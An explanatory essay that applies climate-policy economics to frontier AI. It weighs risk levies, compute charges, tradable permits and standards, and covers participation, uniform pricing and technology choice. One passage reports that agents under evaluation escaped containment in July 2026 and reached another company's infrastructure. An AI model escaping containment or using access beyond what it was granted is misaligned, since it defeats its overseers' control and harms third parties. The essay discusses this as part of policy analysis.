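# When a Uniform International Safety Levy or Standard for Frontier AI Works

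## What a uniform safety levy or standard is, and the three conditions

A uniform international safety levy would charge developers of the most capable AI models for the risk their work imposes on others, at the same rate in every country. A uniform safety standard would set the same minimum level of safety everywhere and bar those developers from training or releasing a model that falls short of it. Economists developed the textbook case for such rules mainly for pollution, and it assumes three conditions: every country takes part, everyone faces the same price, and those regulated can choose how to comply.

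No such regime exists as of December 2026. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, nine governments agreed in November to build a common framework for evaluating models, which is some way short of a common rule. The nine do not include the United States or China. Ten days later, President Trump told a summit of Pacific economies that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran reported in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

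### Frontier training and its cost to others

Frontier training is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. During training, a model learns from vast amounts of data, which takes more computing than any other part of development, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The amount depends on the size of the model, the volume of data and the number of times the model goes over it. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run.

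An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on third parties without compensating them, and that market prices do not reflect. Factory smoke is the classic example. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued that a tax could correct an externality by making the polluter pay for the damage, and such a charge is still called a Pigouvian tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists the catastrophic risks of frontier development among AI's externalities. The developer takes the profit, while society at large and future generations bear the small chance of a disaster, such as humans losing control of a system or someone using one to build a biological weapon. The paper adds that the mere possibility of disaster imposes a cost on society, through fear and the precautions people take. This cost is a weaker basis for a charge, because public fear can be much greater or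 much smaller than the risk warrants.

Some third parties have already borne such costs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that this and other incidents that year happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A charge on sales would not have covered them. Faivre and Cen reach a similar conclusion from tax theory, arguing that when harm arises in production and is hard to undo, the charge should apply upstream, close to the activity that causes it.

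### One training run under a levy and under a standard

In a hypothetical example, a developer expects a $2 billion profit from a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Without special safeguards, the run has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that would cost other people $30 trillion, so the expected cost to others is $3 billion. Safeguards costing $0.5 billion would cut the chance to one in 100,000 and the expected cost to $0.3 billion.

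Without a rule, the developer skips the safeguards, because they would reduce its profit by half a billion dollars and nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Leaving aside what users gain, the world then gains $2 billion and loses $3 billion in expectation, whereas the safer version would have left a surplus of $1.2 billion. The half billion is the developer's safety cost, meaning the money or performance it gives up to make the system safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) and other works call this the "safety tax", but no government collects it, and it is different from the levy.

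Suppose first that governments can charge for risk directly. Faivre and Cen give the usual rule that the rate should approximate the harm one more unit of the activity does to others. The developer then owes $3 billion on the unsafe run and loses money. On the safer run it owes $0.3 billion and still makes a $1.2 billion profit, so it buys the safeguards without anyone ordering it to.

Compute is much easier to charge for than risk, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a tax on the quantity of FLOP each company uses as one possible form. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the hypothetical run owes $1 billion with or without safeguards. The developer leaves the safeguards out because it then keeps $1 billion instead of $0.5 billion. Tripling the rate would make the bill match the expected harm of the unsafe run, but it would also stop the safer version, which was worth having. A flat charge on compute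 therefore reduces the amount of training without directly making the remaining training safer. It may affect safety indirectly through competition. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that among evenly matched rivals, more expensive compute promotes safety only if the production of performance scales faster than the production of safety.

A compromise is to charge for compute and adjust the charge for risk. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes permits for frontier compute, with a multiplier set by independent evaluations, so that a developer with stronger safeguards needs fewer permits for the same run. The scheme caps the total number of permits and lets developers trade them, so the market sets the price rather than a statute. For a single run, the incentive is much like that of a levy on risk.

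Under a standard, the law might say that no run may carry more than a one-in-100,000 chance of such an accident. The developer has to buy the safeguards, makes a net profit of $1.5 billion, and pays nothing for the remaining $0.3 billion of expected harm. Inspectors cannot test a model before it exists, so they would have to judge the run beforehand by its safety plan, the security of the data centre and tests on earlier or smaller models, and then test the finished model before release. A cruder version is a ceiling on training compute, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes as the working assumption for a treaty. He notes that even a low ceiling would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

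| Rule | Developer clears, without safeguards | Developer clears, with safeguards | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $2.0bn | $1.5bn | Trains without safeguards |
| Levy on risk | –$1.0bn | $1.2bn | Trains with safeguards |
| Levy on compute ($1bn) | $1.0bn | $0.5bn | Trains without safeguards |
| Standard | Not permitted | $1.5bn | Trains with safeguards |

The levy on risk and the standard give the same result here, but they can differ. Suppose the run is worth $10 billion and the safeguards cost $4 billion. Under the levy, the developer makes $7 billion if it trains without the safeguards and pays $3 billion, but only $5.7 billion if it adopts them and pays $0.3 billion, so it trains without them. Faivre and Cen note the long-standing objection to corrective taxes that firms may treat them as a fee. An economist could reply that the developer chose correctly, since the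 safeguards cost $4 billion and avoid only $2.7 billion of expected harm, but this holds only if the estimate of harm is right. If the true chance of the accident is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $30 billion, and the levy has let through a run whose expected harm is three times its value. A standard would have blocked it, provided that its tests detected the risk that the estimate missed.

### The three conditions and where they come from

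Universal participation means that every state able to host frontier training applies the rule. States without the chips, power and data centres for such training need not apply it. If one capable state stays out, the developer of the original run can train there without safeguards and make a profit of $2 billion, instead of $1.2 billion under the levy on risk. Leakage is activity that moves abroad in this way or grows there because of the rule. The state that stays out also free-rides, because it benefits from the safety that others pay for.

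Under a uniform levy, every developer pays the same charge for the same added risk, so the total owed should differ when the risk does. In the example, the levy on the safer run is a tenth of the levy on the unsafe one. A uniform standard requires the same level of safety from every developer, although meeting it may cost some far more than others.

Free technology choice means that developers may meet the rule by any method that achieves the required safety. If the law prescribes a safeguard that costs $0.9 billion when a $0.5 billion one would work as well, the extra $0.4 billion buys no additional safety.

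The three conditions appear together in the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Researchers needed a point of comparison for estimating the cost of holding greenhouse gases at a given concentration. *Climate Change 2014* (2015) describes it as the set of scenarios in which all countries start cutting emissions immediately, there is a single global carbon price, and all key technologies are available. The summary calls this a "cost-effective benchmark".

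The chapter *Assessing Transformation Pathways* (Clarke, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "idealized implementation" for cutting emissions where and when that is cheapest, under a single carbon price that applies across all countries and sectors and rises over time. Modellers depart from it in two main ways. In "delayed action" scenarios, the world does too little in the near term and misses the cheapest time to make cuts. "Fragmented action" scenarios have different prices in different countries, so cuts are no longer made where they are cheapest. A separate family of scenarios limits technology, for example by excluding nuclear power or carbon capture and storage. Strictly, then, idealized implementation covers participation, price and timing, and the free use of technology is a further assumption. Modellers can measure how much an assumption matters by dropping it and running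 the model again.

The benchmark has limits that matter when it is applied elsewhere. Modellers fix the outcome in advance (a certain concentration by 2100), so they mainly compare the cost of reaching it. They also assume participation. As Clarke and colleagues say, the models do not structurally represent many social and political forces, and no country in them can weigh up the rule and leave. Finally, "available" means both that a technology exists and that the law permits it. With frontier AI, a developer may be allowed to use any method and still have none that is good enough. Finke discusses proposals to keep limits in place until experts agree that alignment methods, which are meant to make a highly capable system do what its designers intend, work.

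### Where carbon and frontier AI differ

Applying the three conditions to AI relies on an analogy with carbon that the climate results don't establish, but there are reasons to try it. Finke treats the important risks of AI development as falling on all of humanity, not only on the states developing it, much as a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet wherever it is emitted. Christoph adds that cloud providers already meter and bill compute, so a regulator could count it as it counts emissions at a smokestack. He also warns that "Compute is not harm" and that the comparison shouldn't be pushed too far.

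That warning concerns the unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, but two runs of 10²⁷ FLOP can differ enormously in risk, and better algorithms let the same FLOP produce a more capable model each year. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute, but they acknowledge that compute alone does not determine what a system can do, and that specialised models trained with little compute could still be dangerous. There is also no agreed measure of the risk itself. Faivre and Cen call estimates of capability, probability and expected harm in this area inherently speculative, so no regulator could look up the one-in-10,000 figure used in the invented run.

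Frontier AI also involves far fewer actors than carbon, which every economy emits. Only a handful of firms train frontier models, and they depend on a very concentrated supply of chips. This makes training easier to monitor, but it also makes each non-participant matter more and weakens the assumption of competitive markets on which the climate models typically rely.

Rivalry between states is also an obstacle. A country that prices carbon on its own mostly risks losing some industry, but one that slows its frontier AI developers on its own may fear for its military and economic position. The more its rivals hold back, the more it might gain by pressing on. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi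 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He spoke just after Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rivals can evidently still reach some agreements, but a levy that affects the speed of development itself is harder to agree on.

Finally, the harm from AI may be irreversible and come all at once. Climate damage can also be permanent, but it builds up over many years and from many sources. Most of the scenarios that reach the lowest concentrations in Clarke and colleagues' chapter overshoot the target and come back down later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. There may be no way to undo a model's escape from human control or a leak of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). One country's restraint can make up for another's excess emissions, but if a single AI run can cause the whole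 disaster, the caution of other developers does not make up for one developer's recklessness.

### Three meanings of "works"

Such a rule can work in three senses, by being effective, cost-effective, or stable. It is effective if it reduces the total risk from frontier training compared with having no rule. It is cost-effective if it achieves its reduction at the lowest total cost, so even a rule that reduces risk very little can be cost-effective. It is stable if the parties stay in it and comply with it. Finke distinguishes a state that leaves because the agreement has served its purpose from one that leaves before it has, and only the second counts against stability.

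A condition can be necessary for one of these and irrelevant or harmful to another. Uniform pricing is necessary for least cost but not for effectiveness. If one state charged $3 billion for the unsafe run in the first example and another charged $5 billion, and each charged a tenth as much for the safer version, the developer would buy the safeguards in both. Uniform pricing can also reduce stability. Clarke and colleagues report that allocating emission cuts by cost alone, with no payments between regions, would leave developing economies and many fuel exporters with relatively higher costs, which gives them a reason to stay out.

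In most of the climate scenarios, universal participation seems to matter mainly for cost, because the modellers hold the target fixed and participating countries have to make up for those outside. For frontier AI, it directly affects whether the rule works, at least if a state outside the regime can train models as dangerous as anyone else's. If that state can't, the rule may work without it for a time. Finke assumes that outsiders have much less capability, though not a negligible amount, and designs his treaty to keep working despite them.

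Letting developers choose their own technology mostly saves money, but it may reduce safety. If inspectors cannot tell whether an unfamiliar method is as safe as its developer claims, requiring a method they understand could reduce risk more, at a higher cost.

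## What climate models found when each condition was dropped

Climate economists have estimated how much a uniform rule loses when one of its conditions fails, and theirs is the only large quantified test of all three conditions. They used integrated models, computer simulations of the energy system, land use and the economy that usually run to 2100. The IPCC chapter by Clarke and colleagues covers about 1,200 new scenarios from 31 modelling teams.

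A team first runs the model without any climate policy. It then sets a target, such as limiting greenhouse gases in 2100 to about 450 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent, and uses the model to calculate the cheapest way to reach it with all three conditions met. The benchmark cost is the consumption the world gives up compared with the run without policy. The team then drops one condition, keeps the target and runs the model again.

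Because the target stays the same, any loss appears as a higher cost. Comparing each model with its own benchmark removes some of the differences between the models' results, which are large even when all the conditions hold.

For concentrations of 430–480 ppm, which would probably keep warming below 2 °C, the benchmark loss is 1–4% of global consumption in 2030 (median 1.7%), 2–6% in 2050 (median 3.4%) and 3–11% in 2100 (median 4.8%). In the runs without policy, consumption grows by 300% to more than 900% over the century, so the median loss reduces annual growth of 1.6–3% by 0.06 percentage points. These figures exclude the benefits of a cooler climate and cleaner air. Clarke and colleagues estimate that stopping at about 550 ppm would cost one-third to two-thirds less.

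### Removing a technology

To test technology choice, modelers removed or capped one energy source at a time. The IPCC's summary gives the resulting increase in total cost from 2015 to 2100, with the middle range of results and the number of scenarios behind each figure.

| Restriction | Median increase at about 450 ppm | Median increase at about 550 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon capture and storage | 138% (29–297%, 4 scenarios) | 39% (18–78%, 11 scenarios) |
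| No new nuclear plants beyond those under construction | 7% (4–18%, 8 scenarios) | 13% (2–23%, 10 scenarios) |
| Solar and wind limited to 20% of electricity | 6% (2–29%, 8 scenarios) | 8% (5–15%, 10 scenarios) |
| Bioenergy limited to 100 exajoules a year | 64% (44–78%, 8 scenarios) | 18% (4–66%, 12 scenarios) |

Carbon capture and storage traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and stores it underground. Clarke and colleagues say losing it costs so much because it works in many parts of the economy, including steel and cement, and because burning biomass and burying the carbon dioxide removes carbon from the air. Most of the 450 ppm scenarios rely on such removal. Nuclear, wind and solar power mainly produce electricity and can largely replace one another. The cost of banning a technology therefore depends on how well others can replace it, and can be close to zero.

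The median cost of a nuclear phase-out is lower at the stricter target (7%) than at the looser one (13%), but this difference may mean very little, because the two medians come from different sets of scenarios and their ranges overlap. Clarke and colleagues find the opposite pattern overall, with technology generally mattering more as targets tighten.

Most of these results come from EMF 27, a model comparison organised by the Energy Modeling Forum. Nearly all its models could still reach about 550 ppm with a restricted set of technologies, but many could not reach 450 ppm, especially without bioenergy combined with carbon capture. In the table, eleven scenarios without carbon capture reached 550 ppm and only four reached 450 ppm, so the 138% is the median of just those four.

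### Starting late, or without everyone

The benchmark also assumes that countries start immediately. If the world delays further cuts until 2030 and then aims for 430–530 ppm, the IPCC reports median costs 28% higher in 2030–2050 and 15% higher in 2050–2100, provided emissions in 2030 are no more than 55 billion tonnes. Above that level, the increases are 44% and 37%. For targets of 530–650 ppm, the increases are 3–4% if 2030 emissions are no more than 55 billion tonnes and 15–16% if they are higher.

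The percentages for delay and for the loss of a technology are not directly comparable. The technology figures discount future costs at 5% a year, so a dollar spent in 2100 counts for less than two cents in 2015, while the delay figures do not discount at all. Clarke and colleagues report that after a delay the world depends more on having every technology available, and on carbon removal above all, because it must undo the extra emissions. Adding up the separate penalties would therefore probably understate the cost of losing two conditions together.

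An earlier comparison, EMF 22, tested partial participation. The richer industrialised countries, excluding Russia, began cutting emissions at once. Brazil, Russia, India and China joined in 2030, and everyone else in 2050. Only two of the ten models could reach 450 ppm, even when allowed to overshoot it temporarily. Five could hold concentrations below 550 ppm throughout. In the runs that succeeded, total cost over the century rose by between 50% and more than 100%.

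Most of the extra cost fell on the countries that moved early. Latecomers saved money while they waited, but they built more coal plants and other long-lived equipment, and then had to cut emissions faster than if they had joined at the start. For some of them, the later cost exceeded the saving. A country that never joins can also lose money if it exports fossil fuels, because the participants buy less of them.

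Leakage probably makes these estimates too favourable. Clarke and colleagues note that many models of the energy sector include trade only in basic energy goods and carbon permits, so they cannot show the full movement of polluting industry to countries outside the rule. In the studies that the chapter reviews, charging imports for their carbon content protected exposed industries but did not save much money globally.

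### Nordhaus's participation formula

It is hard to see from the large models why partial participation costs so much. *The Impact of Treaty Nonparticipation on the Costs of Slowing Global Warming* (Nordhaus, 2009) examines this question for climate treaties, and the participation formula associated with Nordhaus offers a simple explanation. If a treaty covers a share φ of the world's emissions, reaching the same global cut costs φ^(1−θ) times as much as it would with full participation.

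The exponent θ describes how quickly costs rise as cuts deepen. In DICE, Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, cutting a share μ of emissions costs a fraction θ₁μ^θ of output, where θ₁ is the cost of eliminating all emissions. If only a share φ of emissions is covered, and the participants also produce a share φ of world output, they must cut their own emissions by μ/φ to deliver the same global cut. This costs them θ₁(μ/φ)^θ of their output. Multiplying by φ turns this into a share of world output, θ₁μ^θ × φ^(1−θ), where θ₁μ^θ is the cost with full participation and φ^(1−θ) is the penalty for partial participation.

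Some older versions of DICE set θ at 2.8, which makes the multiplier about 3.5 when half of emissions are covered. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) uses the same form of cost function with an exponent of 2.6, which lowers the multiplier to about 3.0.

| Share of emissions covered | Cost multiplier, θ = 2.8 | Cost multiplier, θ = 2.6 | Largest possible global cut |
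|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.21 | 1.18 | 90% |
| 75% | 1.68 | 1.58 | 75% |
| 50% | 3.48 | 3.03 | 50% |
| 25% | 12.1 | 9.2 | 25% |

The penalty is small at first and then climbs steeply. It arises because treaty members spend heavily on difficult cuts while easy ones outside the treaty are not made. If costs rose in proportion to the cut (θ = 1), there would be no penalty, because the total cost would not depend on who made the cuts.

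The 2023 model estimates that eliminating all emissions in 2020 would cost about 11% of output. On that estimate, a 30% global cut costs 0.48% of world output if every country takes part. If participants account for only half of emissions, they must cut their own by 60%, which costs 2.9% of their output, or about 1.45% of the world's. The world cost is then three times as high as under full participation, and each participant's cost is six times as high. This gives participants a strong reason to leave, which Nordhaus later proposed to counter with climate clubs, whose members penalise outsiders through trade.

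For ambitious targets, the last column of the table matters more than the multipliers. Unless they also remove carbon from the air, participants cannot cut more than they emit, so a treaty covering half of emissions can cut the total by at most half. The formula would still produce a multiplier for a 70% cut, but it would be meaningless. The formula also assumes that everyone's costs rise in the same way and that outsiders' emissions don't change. If the treaty caused emissions to rise elsewhere (leakage), participants would have to offset that increase too.

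EMF 22 found a smaller increase than the tripling in the formula, but the two are consistent. In EMF 22, the countries that started outside the agreement joined in 2030 and 2050, whereas the formula holds coverage fixed. The EMF 22 range also excludes the models that failed.

### What the tests say about a single price

None of these results isolates the effect of uniform pricing very well. A country outside the treaty effectively has a carbon price of zero, so partial participation also violates the uniform-price condition. Most modellers who study partial participation still assume one efficient price within each participating country.

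Rules that treat sectors or gases differently come closest to a separate test. The chapter cites a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which exempting energy-intensive industries raises the cost of a 550 ppm target by 50% in 2050. Leaving out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide raises it by 75%. Exemptions are the most extreme form of unequal pricing, so these figures don't show what a modest difference in rates would cost.

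Another study found that charging different prices inside and outside the European Union's emissions trading scheme, and requiring a share of renewable energy, could double the cost of meeting the Union's 2020 goals. It is hard to know how much of the increase comes from the different prices, since the renewable requirement also restricts technology. Clarke and colleagues add that governments may want such requirements for energy security or cleaner local air, benefits that the cost figures leave out.

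### Two reasons to distrust the percentages

A model that fails to reach the target produces no cost estimate, so it drops out of the average. Suppose a restriction raises costs by an average of 60% in five of ten models, while in the other five the carbon price climbs until the program can no longer solve the run. The published figure will be 60%, which leaves out the models where the restriction did the most damage. The reported cost increases are therefore probably too low, particularly for strict targets. The benchmark has the same problem, because models with high mitigation costs may fail to reach 450 ppm even when every condition holds.

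A failed run doesn't prove that a target is impossible, though. Sometimes it reflects a physical limit, as when the world has already emitted too much and has no way of removing carbon. More often, according to Clarke and colleagues, the modellers have pushed the model beyond the range it was built for. Another model, or a later version of the same one, may solve the same case. So the two successes out of ten in EMF 22 indicate difficulty, but they don't mean there is a 20% chance of success. Success rates are even harder to interpret outside organised comparisons, because researchers generally publish only the runs that worked.

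The other reason is that the benchmark, a single carbon price, is cheapest when markets otherwise work well, but real economies have fuel taxes, underfunded research and investors with limited foresight. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that, under such conditions, the idealised approach "may not be the least-cost strategy".

The distortions can raise or lower costs. High existing energy taxes can make a carbon price much more expensive than the models suggest. A government can lower the cost by using the revenue to reduce other harmful taxes or by correcting underinvestment in research, although the benefit of swapping taxes varies by country and sometimes disappears. The highest losses across the benchmark scenarios came from a model that emphasises market imperfections, short-sighted investors and slow-changing infrastructure. A departure from the benchmark may therefore save money if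 it corrects one of these problems, and the standard tests would mostly miss that saving.

The estimates are also dated. Barrage and Nordhaus find a lower cost of limiting warming to 2 °C than the previous version of their model did. In their model, the cost of eliminating emissions falls from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% in 2100, as cleaner technology improves and economies emit less per dollar of output. Cheaper technology lowers the cost of any given emissions cut, but it doesn't change the participation multiplier unless the exponent also changes.

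### Using the method for frontier AI

The procedure carries over fairly well to frontier AI. An analyst can set a tolerable level of total risk, find the cheapest regime that achieves it when all three conditions hold, and then drop the conditions one at a time and in combination. The climate work also suggests asking first whether the target can still be met, then what meeting it would cost in total, and then who would pay. Starting with the average cost would hide the cases in which the regime cannot meet the target.

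The climate models' numbers do not apply to frontier AI. Nordhaus's formula works because a participant can cut an extra tonne to make up for one emitted elsewhere. Suppose two developers each plan a run with a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, and safeguards would reduce each chance to one in 100,000. If both follow the rule, the total risk is about one in 50,000. If one stays outside the rule and trains without safeguards, the total risk is at least one in 10,000, even if the other cancels its run. No amount of spending by the participant can bring the total down to one in 50,000, so no multiplier describes the loss.

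AI safety also has no equivalent of θ, the exponent in DICE that summarises detailed studies of energy technologies, because nobody has a comparable curve for the cost of making AI systems safer. It may be cheap to remove most of the risk and extremely expensive to remove the rest, or one breakthrough may remove nearly all of it. For technology choice, restricting nuclear power raised modelled costs by 7%, compared with 138% for carbon capture. By analogy, prohibiting one of several interchangeable safeguards would cost developers little. But if the only method that could control a highly capable system is forbidden or doesn't exist yet, developers could not make that system safe, just as some models could not reach 450 ppm.

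## When one price, or one standard, for all is the cheapest rule

A small example can isolate the effect of a single price, which the climate models never did. Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, can both reduce the risk they impose on others. To remove *a* units of risk, A pays *a*² million dollars and B pays three times as much, 3*a*² million. A treaty requires them to remove a combined 8 units.

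If the treaty sets the same cut for both, each removes 4 units. A spends $16 million and B $48 million, a total of $64 million. Suppose governments instead charge $12 million for every unit of risk a developer leaves in place. Each developer then keeps cutting until the next unit would cost $12 million. This marginal cost is 2*a for A and 6*a for B, so A stops at 6 units and B at 2. They still remove 8 units, but the total cost falls to $48 million.

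### Why equal marginal costs give the lowest total

When both developers cut 4 units, the last unit costs A $8 million and B $24 million. Shifting cuts from B to A therefore saves money until their marginal costs are equal. If A cuts *a* units and B cuts the remaining 8 − *a*, the total cost is *a*² + 3(8 − *a*)². Its slope, 2*a* − 6(8 − *a*), is zero when *a* = 6. This is a minimum because each further cut costs either developer more than the last.

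If A cuts *d* units more or less than 6 and B makes up the difference, the total cost is 48 + 4*d*² million dollars. Because the extra cost grows with the square of *d*, small differences in price add little to the total. Charging A $13 million and B $9 million per unit leads to cuts of 6.5 and 1.5 units and a total of $49 million, about 2% above the minimum. Exempting B entirely leaves A to make all 8 units of cuts, which brings the total back up to $64 million.

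A uniform price can divide the cuts efficiently even if governments don't know each developer's costs, but they need some knowledge of costs to choose the right price. A charge of $9 million per unit, for example, would produce only 6 units of cuts. Tradable permits avoid this problem. Suppose each developer starts with 10 units of risk, and governments issue 12 permits, six to each. A cuts 6 units and sells its two spare permits to B for $12 million each. A's net cost is $12 million instead of the $16 million under equal cuts, and B's is $36 million instead of $48 million.

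Under the levy, the developers also pay $144 million for the 12 units of risk that remain, which is three times the cost of the cuts. This money goes to governments, so it isn't a loss to the world as a whole, but it is a loss to the developers, who will probably prefer free permits.

Free permits have their own problems. *AI Cap-and-Trade*, which aims at efficient computing and lower emissions rather than safety, describes two common ways to allocate them. Grandfathering gives each firm permits for a fraction of its past emissions. For frontier AI, this would reward the developers that took the most risk before the rule began, although it wouldn't change the cheapest way to divide the cuts. Benchmarking ties a firm's permits to its current output, so a developer could earn more permits by producing more.

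A uniform standard is as cheap as a uniform price if developers have the same costs, because equal cuts in risk then mean equal marginal costs. It can also be the cheapest rule when costs differ, if the harm depends on the weakest developer. Suppose A and B hold equally capable models and the danger is theft. A thief needs to break into only one developer, so extra security at A doesn't offset poor security at B. The $48 million solution assumes that a unit of risk removed by A is as good as one removed by B, which is reasonable for accident risk but not for this kind of theft.

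### Charging for compute when the risk differs

Now suppose the units measure compute instead of risk, and B's training is three times as dangerous per unit as A's. A charge of $12 million per unit of compute still leads A to cut 6 units and B to cut 2, at a cost of $48 million. This removes 12 units of risk, 6 from each developer. Charging A $6 million per unit and B $18 million removes the same amount of risk for $36 million.

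| Charge per unit of compute (A, B) | Compute cut (A, B) | Risk removed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12m, $12m | 6, 2 | 12 | $48m |
| $8m, $16m | 4, 2.67 | 12 | $37.3m |
| $6m, $18m | 3, 3 | 12 | $36m |

In the cheapest case, both developers pay $6 million per unit of risk. A uniform price on risk therefore means a higher charge per unit of compute when that compute is riskier.

The permits Christoph proposed in February 2026 would work this way. If independent evaluators gave B a risk multiplier of three, it would need three permits for each unit of compute, so a permit price of $6 million would mean a charge of $18 million per unit. The multiplier doesn't have to be exact to save money. A multiplier of two would produce the charges in the middle row of the table, which capture almost 90% of the possible saving. The same error would do more damage to the cap, because each unit of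 compute B still used would carry 50% more risk than its permits covered.

Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator would identify high-stakes training runs by their compute and by signs of capability, and random audits and escalating penalties would make it cheaper to comply than to cheat. He acknowledges that defining which runs count would be hard, that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring to spy on private innovation. He also notes that carbon markets took years to calibrate. The European Union issued too many permits at first, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph puts the fall in covered emissions at roughly 47%, though other policies and cheaper renewable energy presumably contributed.

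He models the multiplier on banking, where regulators require more capital against riskier assets. The comparison is useful, but such risk ratings can be wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held large amounts of mortgage securities that counted as nearly safe but were not. An international permit scheme would also tempt governments to ask their own evaluators to give a national champion a low multiplier. If they did, permits would still trade at one price everywhere, but companies in different countries would pay different amounts for the same risk.

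### Rich and poor countries

A single price minimises total spending, but a dollar matters more to a poor country than to a rich one. In *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions?*, Chichilnisky and Heal (1994) modelled countries that value both their own income and a cleaner atmosphere. They found that efficiency does not generally require equal marginal abatement costs. Without payments between countries, marginal costs should be higher where an extra dollar of income matters less, usually in richer countries. Sheeran (2006), in a later note on the dispute, *Who Should Abate Carbon Emissions?*, says economists commonly believe that unequal marginal costs reduce global efficiency.

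Suppose an extra dollar is worth three times as much to people in A's country as to people in B's, and each government returns the levy revenue to its own citizens. If each dollar of A's costs counts three times, the same number of units costs as much at A as at B. The best division without transfers is then 4 units each, which requires a charge of $8 million in the poor country and $24 million in the rich one. The total dollar cost rises from $48 million to $64 million, but the poor country's share falls from $36 million to $16 million.

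Both countries would do better than this if they kept the single price of $12 million and the rich country paid the poor one $28 million. The poor country's net cost would then be $8 million instead of $16 million, and the rich country's would be $40 million instead of $48 million. In practice, the argument depends on whether the rich country would pay. Chichilnisky and Heal call the conditions for equal marginal costs "quite restrictive", because they amount to ignoring distribution or assuming that countries can make lump-sum transfers (fixed payments that don't depend on how much each cuts).

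Permits can serve as the transfer, because countries can sell the ones they don't need. Prat (2000) shows that if countries hold fixed shares of the permits, trade equalizes the marginal product of emissions across countries, whatever the shares. The shares determine who gains. Each set of shares also has one efficient total number of permits, but countries voting on the total may not choose it. In a version of the model with identical tastes and equal shares, countries vote for too much pollution when most of them are poorer than the average, as they are in reality. An AI treaty that gave permits to countries without frontier developers could have the same problem, because governments in need of income might vote for a looser cap.

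It is unclear how much income differences between countries matter for frontier AI. Few countries host frontier training, so compliance costs would burden fewer poor countries. But the two main hosts, the United States and China, differ greatly in income per person. Payments could compensate for that difference more easily than for a feared loss of military position.

The levy or permit sales could also fund transfers. Christoph would spend auction revenue on audits and evaluation in countries that lack them, and Faivre and Cen list redistribution and paying for oversight among the main reasons to tax AI. This income would shrink if the levy succeeded in reducing risk, so relying on it alone to fund permanent inspectors would be unwise.

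### When other prices are already wrong

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others is no longer generally the best policy. A uniform levy can therefore be the wrong choice when developers already face different rules.

Suppose liability law in A's home country already costs A $4 million for each unit of risk, while B faces no similar cost. A uniform levy of $9 million per unit then gives A a total incentive of $13 million and B one of $9 million, and removing 8 units costs $49 million. Levies of $8 million on A and $12 million on B would give both the same total incentive of $12 million and cut the cost to $48 million, so here the treaty should charge unequal rates. The saving is small, though, and a treaty might reasonably give it up for simplicity.

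Subsidies could do more damage. If B's government refunds the levy on every unit of risk, B has no reason to cut anything, even though the treaty sets the same rate for both. A must then make all 8 cuts, at a cost of $64 million. A treaty on uniform pricing would have to cover such refunds as well as the rate. Fixed subsidies that don't rise with a developer's risk would matter less.

Market power is harder to allow for. A company with few competitors may already limit its sales to keep prices high, so a levy equal to the full harm can reduce useful output too far. A race between developers may have the opposite effect, leading them to train too soon and with too little care.

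None of this justifies unequal rates in general, because governments would have to measure each distortion to set them well, and every developer would lobby for an exception. But second-best theory casts doubt on Christoph's conclusion that imperfect pricing is better than no pricing. A charge on training compute alone might lead developers to improve their systems with computing that isn't charged, such as by letting a finished model run longer on each answer. If regulators found that harder to monitor, the levy could make the world less safe.

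### Whether to fix the price or the quantity

So far, governments have known what the cuts cost. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked what they should fix when they are unsure, the price of a unit or the number of units. Developers learn their true costs before they act, but governments have to set the rule in advance. His answer, for marginal costs and benefits that follow straight lines, is:

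Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Δ is the expected gain from using a price instead of a limit, so a positive value favours the price. B is the benefit of removing risk and C is the cost. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as cuts deepen. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, which is zero or negative. If harm rises steeply with risk, B″ is strongly negative, because the first cuts prevent far more harm than later ones. σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, which measures how large that error is likely to be.

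For A and B together, marginal cost rises by $1.5 million with each unit cut, so C″ is 1.5. Suppose marginal cost turns out to be $3 million higher or lower than expected, with equal probability, so σ² is 9. A levy of $12 million then produces 6 units of cuts if costs are high and 10 if they are low, while a limit produces 8 either way.

If every unit of risk does $12 million of harm, B″ is zero and the levy leads developers to cut risk by the right amount, less when cuts are expensive and more when they are cheap. The limit requires them to cut two units too many or two too few, for an average loss of $3 million. Now suppose the marginal benefit of cutting risk is still $12 million at 8 units, but falls by $6 million with each additional unit. Under the levy, developers stop at 6 units when costs are high, although cutting a further unit would prevent almost $24 million of harm. In this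 case the limit is better by $9 million on average.

| B″ | Δ if marginal cost is off by $3m | Δ if marginal cost is off by $6m |
|---|---|---|
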